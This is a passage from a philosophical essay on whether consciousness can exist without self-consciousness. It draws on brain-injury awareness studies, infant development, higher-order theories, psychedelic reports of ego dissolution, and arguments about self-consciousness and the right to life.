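In Hart's study, people with poor awareness at 45 days tended to have poor awareness at one year. On one of the two questionnaires, those who had taken longer to follow commands after the injury also had poorer awareness. But in the study of 60 people, injury severity, age, mood, mental flexibility and a return to normal activities predicted awareness no better than time alone. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

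Some patients never gain much insight into their impairments. Prigatano and Sherer mention people with severe, persistent unawareness whom clinicians followed for 20 to 25 years. Such people may find it hard to keep a job. In one rehabilitation programme, patients with poor awareness had a quarter of the odds of being employed about two and a half years after injury, compared with patients who judged their impairments more accurately. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for injury severity and other cognitive problems.

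Treatment may help people become more aware of their impairments. The clinical review describes an experiment in which 54 people with head injuries cooked a meal four times over two weeks. Those who watched a video of themselves and discussed it with a therapist made fewer errors and rated themselves more accurately than those who received other kinds of feedback, without becoming more distressed. Across three small randomised trials with a total of 62 patients, feedback improved awareness by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.16.

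These patients could evidently still learn about themselves when the evidence was in front of them. It is less certain that they came to believe what they learned, because after several sessions a patient may know which answers the therapist considers accurate and give them without believing them.

### Being wrong about oneself

To answer the question "How much of a problem do I have in remembering names?", the man from the motorcycle crash has to understand that it is about him and form an opinion of his own memory. Only someone who can think of himself as himself could wrongly answer that he has no problem. A high discrepancy score is therefore evidence that he *has* reflective self-consciousness.

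The injured man knows he is talking about himself, but what he believes about himself is false. His error differs from that of Oedipus, who had a true belief about Laius's killer without realising that he himself was the killer.

Prigatano and Sherer would say that this leaves something out, because they regard impaired self-awareness as a disturbance of experience as well as of belief, in which the patient does not *feel* his impairment. This is plausible for Anton's patients, who apparently did not experience their blindness as blindness. But a person can fail to experience one fact about himself while experiencing many others. Someone who does not feel that his memory has got worse can still feel tired, know that the tiredness is his and want to go home because of it. His unawareness is no reason to think that he lacks minimal self-awareness, and none of the questionnaires or interviews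 tests for minimal self-awareness.

A patient who does not notice his mistakes while making toast may still be able to reflect when asked, like the driver who changes lanes without thinking about herself. So although he seems to be a better example of consciousness without self-consciousness, he may not lack the capacity for self-consciousness.

The patients do show that parts of reflective self-consciousness can be impaired separately. One person can be accurate about his weak leg but badly wrong about his memory, or can describe a problem in an interview and then fail to notice it in the kitchen. The 24-year-old in Mamman's records knew that he had trouble speaking and could name the techniques that would help, but he did not use them consistently. All these patients are conscious but unable to assess themselves accurately. They still have some awareness of self, so premise 2 of the argument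 from timelines, that the person is not self-conscious, is false of them.

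## What the timelines imply for theories of consciousness

Patients who misjudge their own abilities can still think about themselves, so the best candidates for consciousness without reflective self-consciousness are infants and people in the first weeks after a severe brain injury. Philosophers have three main views of how consciousness and self-consciousness are related, and these have different implications for cases like the one-year-old who trips and bangs her forehead.

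| View | Does she feel pain? | Is she aware of herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Separability thesis: consciousness does not require self-consciousness | Probably | Not necessarily |
| Minimal self thesis: every experience includes an implicit sense that it is one's own | Probably | Yes, if she feels anything |
| Higher-order theory: a mental state is conscious only if one represents oneself as being in it | Only if she can represent herself as being in pain | Yes, if she feels anything |

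### Separating consciousness from self-consciousness

Damasio's account of consciousness emphasises wakefulness, reflection and knowledge of one's own existence. In *What Was I Thinking?*, a review of one of Damasio's books, Block (2010) replied that this is one kind of consciousness, which might be called self-consciousness, and that anyone who has had a headache or tasted chocolate knows another kind.

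In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use the word for different things. He distinguished phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Someone who confuses the two might show that a baby cannot reason about what is in front of her and wrongly conclude that she does not experience it.

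If the argument from timelines succeeds, it supports Block's view, but his distinctions also make it harder to establish that the one-year-old is in pain. Many experiments with infants test whether the brain has learned a pattern, which it might do without any conscious experience. Block (2009), in *Comparing the major theories of consciousness*, raised a similar objection to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system combines. The theory predicts that consciousness drops during a seizure, but intelligence drops too, so the prediction would fit a theory of intelligence equally well. Block adds that mice might have experiences without much intelligence. By the same reasoning, a baby who failed every test of pattern learning might still feel pain.

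Complicated behaviour does not prove consciousness either. Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, describe Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres through suburban Ontario to his parents-in-law's home and stabbed them both, apparently without being conscious. They use his case to question whether patients who follow instructions in a brain scanner must be conscious, although they think the evidence on balance suggests that these patients are.

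A stronger version of the separability thesis holds that self-consciousness can also occur without experience. No child or patient in the timelines clearly shows this, but Levy (2024) suggests it is possible in principle. He thinks self-consciousness, unlike phenomenal consciousness, can be defined by what it does, so even a machine might be self-conscious, keeping track of its own states while feeling nothing. This is a reason to think the two concepts differ, but it does not show that the human brain has a separate system for each.

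### An implicit self in every experience

Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher, who defend the minimal self thesis, could agree that the one-year-old is in pain and cannot recognise herself. On their view, when her forehead hurts, she feels the pain as hers. To pass the mark test, she has to recognise that the child she sees in the mirror is herself, and she could fail to do that for years while still feeling every pain as her own.

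Some psychologists think self-awareness develops even later than the age at which children pass the mirror test. Zahavi (2004), in *The embodied self-awareness of the infant*, describes an experiment in which children saw a box for sweets and then found that it contained pencils. When asked what they had first thought was inside, between half and two-thirds of three-year-olds said pencils. Three-year-olds also tend to say that another child who has not looked inside will expect pencils. The psychologist Alison Gopnik concludes that children learn about their own minds the same way they learn about other people's, by applying a theory of how minds work. Children usually pass such tests at about four.

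Zahavi thinks this conclusion goes far beyond the evidence, which concerns only past beliefs that turned out to be false. A three-year-old who has lost track of what she believed a minute ago may still be aware of what she is seeing now. He also agrees with Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's argument that if people knew their own minds only from evidence that others also have, they could not know about headaches they had kept to themselves. But if people already have information about their own mental states, they do not need a theory to discover them.

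These are good reasons not to treat any test that toddlers fail as a test of minimal self-awareness. It is harder to say what would count as evidence against the minimal self thesis. One possibility is a person whose experiences do not seem to be her own. Some people with schizophrenia report that thoughts in their heads are not theirs. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts quote a patient, Kean, who wrote of having thoughts, emotions and actions but said that "none of them belong to me anymore". Yet Kean also described this as an emptiness "that only I can feel". According to Picolas, Zahavi similarly replies that such a patient still has the strange thoughts in the first person and does not have to work out that they are there, as she would with someone else's.

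The reply protects the thesis but weakens it. If an experience counts as a patient's own whenever she has it, no patient could report an experience that was not hers. The thesis would then amount to little more than the claim that every pain is somebody's, which Block could also accept.

A stronger version would hold that people *feel* their experiences to be their own. Bermúdez's objection to the idea that people have a feeling of owning their bodies seems to apply here too. If the feeling is a bare sensation, like an itch, it is unclear how it could convey that something is mine. If it represents something *as* mine, it is hard to distinguish from the judgement of ownership it was supposed to explain.

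Philosophers who have looked for such a feeling in their own experience disagree about whether it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a dispute between Uriah Kriegel, who thinks people are always aware of themselves at the edge of their attention, and Rocco Gennaro, who doubts it. Gennaro argues that when people are watching a film or putting together a bookcase, any such awareness is much less obvious than, say, what they see out of the corner of their eye. Studies of infants and unresponsive patients cannot settle this dispute, because neither group can describe how their experiences feel.

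### Higher-order theories and the infant objection

Higher-order theories start from the fact that people can perceive things unconsciously. After damage to the main visual area of the brain, some people seem to be blind in part of their visual field but can guess quite accurately what is there, a condition called *blindsight*. A patient known as D.F. cannot tell which way a slot is turned, but she can post a letter through it almost normally. Higher-order theorists think these patients lack awareness of their own seeing. They conclude that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it.

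In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, this awareness is a thought such as "I am in pain". The thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, which would need another, and so on.

Higher-order theories therefore require a kind of self-consciousness for all experience, but not the kind clinicians usually test. The man with the motorcycle thinks he is at work, but he complains about his leg, so he can evidently represent himself as being in pain. People who overrate their memories are not a problem for these theories either, but infants are, because of the following argument.

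1. A mental state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in it.
2. To do this, she needs concepts of mental states, such as pain or seeing.
3. Young infants do not have these concepts.
4. So young infants have no conscious experiences.

Few people believe the conclusion, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers used to accept it. In passages that Zahavi quotes and discusses, he argued that only a creature with a theory of mind can think about its own experiences, and that most animals and young infants lack one. He concluded that there is nothing it is like for them to feel pain or pleasure, and he considered the common belief to the contrary groundless. In his view, people imagine what an animal feels, and because their own mental image is conscious, they assume that the animal's experience is too.

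In *Experience versus thought*, Carruthers held that an experience is conscious if it is available to a part of the mind that can produce thoughts about it, even if no such thought occurs. This makes the theory more plausible for adults, who do not seem to comment inwardly on everything they see. But under this theory, an infant whose mind lacks that part would still have no conscious experiences.

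Carruthers's position is consistent, but it is very hard to believe. According to Zahavi, it rules out consciousness in children under three. If so, a one-year-old who screams feels nothing, and babies who screamed when surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia felt nothing either. The position would also reverse the usual timeline, because a two-year-old who wiped a smudge off her nose and then hid her face from the mirror would have recognised herself, and behaved as if embarrassed, before she had ever had an experience.

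Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories. He now defends a *first-order* theory, on which a perception is conscious if it is available in the right way to guide thought and action, whether or not the person is aware of having it. Such a theory can easily count infants as conscious. *Animal consciousness might not matter* notes that on a first-order theory, consciousness will be widespread among animals, perhaps even present in insects.

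Gennaro keeps the higher-order theory but denies that infants lack the necessary concepts, because he thinks simpler ones will do. A creature that has no concept of an *experience of green* might still have the concept of *seeing green*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Gennaro wrote with Carruthers, describes a dilemma for this reply when it is applied to animals, and the same dilemma seems to arise for infants. In one sense, to see something is just to have one's eyes pointing at it. A baby who follows her mother's gaze to a toy may understand seeing in this sense without any idea that her mother has a mind. A concept of seeing as a mental state would be enough for the theory, but it is less plausible that a young baby has it.

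Gennaro also cites evidence that animals understand minds. Crows and scrub jays, for example, return alone to move food that other animals saw them hide. The closest evidence in infants is that 12-month-olds' brains register their own mistakes and that 20-month-olds ask for help when they don't know something. But if consciousness depends on such abilities, Gennaro has to assume that newborns have them long before anyone can detect them, or accept that babies feel nothing for months after birth.

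Rosenthal instead holds that the thought that makes an experience conscious can use very simple concepts. An infant needs only some way of distinguishing herself from everything else, not an idea of herself as a person with a past. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that higher-order thoughts sound less intellectual given that they are rarely conscious. It also distinguishes them from metacognition, since a person can be aware of a mental state without being able to assess it. So an infant who cannot tell whether she knows where a toy is might still be aware of seeing the box.

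This greatly reduces the difficulty, and newborns who respond differently to their own hand and to someone else's finger may already have the thin concept of self required. But the thought must also be about a mental state, and telling the two apart is not the same as representing oneself as *feeling* something. If the requirement is weakened much further, too many creatures will meet it. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, for instance, suggests that the higher-order representation can be implicit in how an experience affects other mental states and behaviour. But any animal's drinking implicitly reflects its thirst, so even very simple animals might count as conscious.

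Thin, unconscious thoughts are also hard to detect in a creature that cannot speak. In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) argues that behaviour can show that an animal has a mental state but not that the state is conscious, because unconscious perceptions also affect what people do. He thinks scientists should develop the best theory of consciousness they can for humans, who can report their experiences, and then apply it to animals.

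If the same method applies to infants, it undermines premise 1 of the argument from timelines, because a baby's cries would not be enough to show that she is conscious. Researchers also could not use infants to test higher-order theories, since they would have to choose a theory before they could say what infants experience. Rosenthal is right that behaviour alone proves little, but a theory based on adults' reports has the least support when it is applied to those who cannot report anything. If two theories explained adults equally well and only one implied that a baby feels nothing when she bangs her head, that would be a good reason to prefer the other.

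Brain research may eventually help. Some higher-order theorists think that the thoughts that make experiences conscious occur in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. If consciousness depends on activity there that infants lack, infants are probably not conscious. However, people remain conscious after extensive damage to this area, including lobotomies. Gennaro suggests several other regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. Patient R had lost nearly all of this region and was plainly still conscious, although the others Gennaro lists might have been enough.

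### Reports of experience without a self

Unlike infants, adults who temporarily lose their sense of self can describe the experience afterwards. Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, studied 14 people who inhaled 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, at ceremonies in the Netherlands and Spain. As soon as the effects wore off, a researcher interviewed each participant, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what the experience had been like from moment to moment and discouraged people from explaining it.

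Six of the 14 described a phase with simple shapes or colours but no thoughts, personal story or ordinary sense of having a body. One felt the presence of a rose-coloured pyramid without seeing it. Four described a more extreme phase with no space, time or thoughts and no distinction between themselves and the world. One of these four said both "I was not there" and "I was everything".

Eight people described the return of ordinary experience. In one example from Timmermann and colleagues, sounds came back first, then bodily sensations, awareness of the room, and finally thoughts and the *narrative self*, which is close to the autobiographical self. This resembles recovery from a head injury, in which patients feel and hear things before they know what has happened to them. But the order varied between people, and for some the return was sudden.

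If people can hear before their narrative self returns, then hearing does not require a narrative self, which is consistent with all three views. The more extreme reports matter more, because an experience with no distinction between self and world would presumably not feel as though it belonged to anyone. That would refute the stronger version of the minimal self thesis. It would be less damaging to higher-order theories, because the person could still have had an unconscious thought about the experience.

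Defenders of the minimal self can object that the participants remembered these states as their own. The person who "was not there" also reported a glimpse of "wholeness". If the experience belonged to no one, it is strange that this person in particular could remember it from the inside. Bermúdez counts autobiographical memory among the kinds of information guaranteed to be about oneself.

But this shows only whose experience it was, not how it seemed at the time. Remembering the experience could have added the sense of ownership. Someone absorbed in a film can think the next day, "I saw that", even if she never thought of herself while watching it. A faint sense of self could also have been present and then forgotten. At the Spanish ceremony, where the doses were higher, five of the eight participants found some moments difficult or impossible to recall.

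EEG recordings did not resolve the question. The alpha rhythm weakened after people took the drug, but the recordings of those who reported a complete loss of self looked much like everyone else's. The researchers averaged each person's activity over several minutes, which could easily have hidden a brief difference. They recommend asking people about the experience during it. This would reduce the reliance on memory, but people who cannot think would be unable to answer, and anyone who reported having no self would be reflecting on her own state.

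### What self-consciousness adds to a right to life

The difference between having experiences and thinking about oneself may affect how doctors should treat a patient. Levy and Savulescu think phenomenal consciousness is enough to make someone a *moral patient*, a being whose welfare counts. If a patient who seems to be in a vegetative state can suffer, doctors have reason to give her painkillers, and perhaps sedatives or antidepressants. But Levy and Savulescu do not think being able to suffer gives her a right to life.

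They argue that if someone has experiences but no idea of herself as existing over time, only what each experience is like can matter to her. Her life can matter to her only if she can care how it goes, which requires her to think of herself as lasting through time, recall her past, make plans and have preferences about her future. On this view, a right to life depends on something close to an autobiographical self. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Self-consciousness and moral status* (2015) discusses an earlier argument of this kind by the philosopher Michael Tooley, who proposed in 1972 that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences.

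Levy and Savulescu conclude that if a patient has experiences without being self-conscious, doctors should take her experiences into account but have little reason to keep her alive. They make an exception for patients who have a good chance of recovering self-consciousness.

This argument has the unwelcome implication that newborns have no right to life, because they have no plans and probably no idea that they will exist tomorrow. A supporter could reply that newborns will normally become self-conscious, but that would base their right to life on what they will become, not on anything that matters to them now. K.C. could not relive any event from his past, yet few people would say that he had lost his right to life. Having preferences about one's future therefore seems more important to the argument than being able to remember one's past.

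Shepherd (2017) argues in *The moral insignificance of self-consciousness* that self-consciousness does not create strong moral reasons against harming or killing someone. One reason to agree with him is that pain is bad for a one-year-old whether or not she can think of it as hers. It may even be worse for her, because she cannot tell herself that it will soon be over. The capacity to suffer therefore seems enough to give someone a strong claim to care.

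Levy and Savulescu accept that suffering matters, so the disagreement is mainly about death. A critic could argue that an infant who would have enjoyed the rest of her life loses a great deal by dying, even if she has never thought about her future. To answer this, Levy and Savulescu need to show that losing a future is bad only for someone who can care about having one. The critic's argument would not always favour keeping a patient alive, since a patient whose future holds only pain may lose little by dying.

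There is also no reliable test for self-consciousness. Levy and Savulescu suggest that great apes, whales and dolphins might have a right to life, partly because they pass tests such as the mirror test. But many healthy Kenyan children fail that test. Levy and Savulescu hoped researchers would find a way to ask patients about their hopes and fears for the future. The patient who later answered yes-or-no questions through mental imagery came closer to this, although the questions were about facts, not preferences. Levy and Savulescu also accept that a self-conscious patient may be unable to communicate in any such way. So even a doctor who agrees with their argument could not treat a patient's failure to respond as proof that the patient does not care whether she lives.
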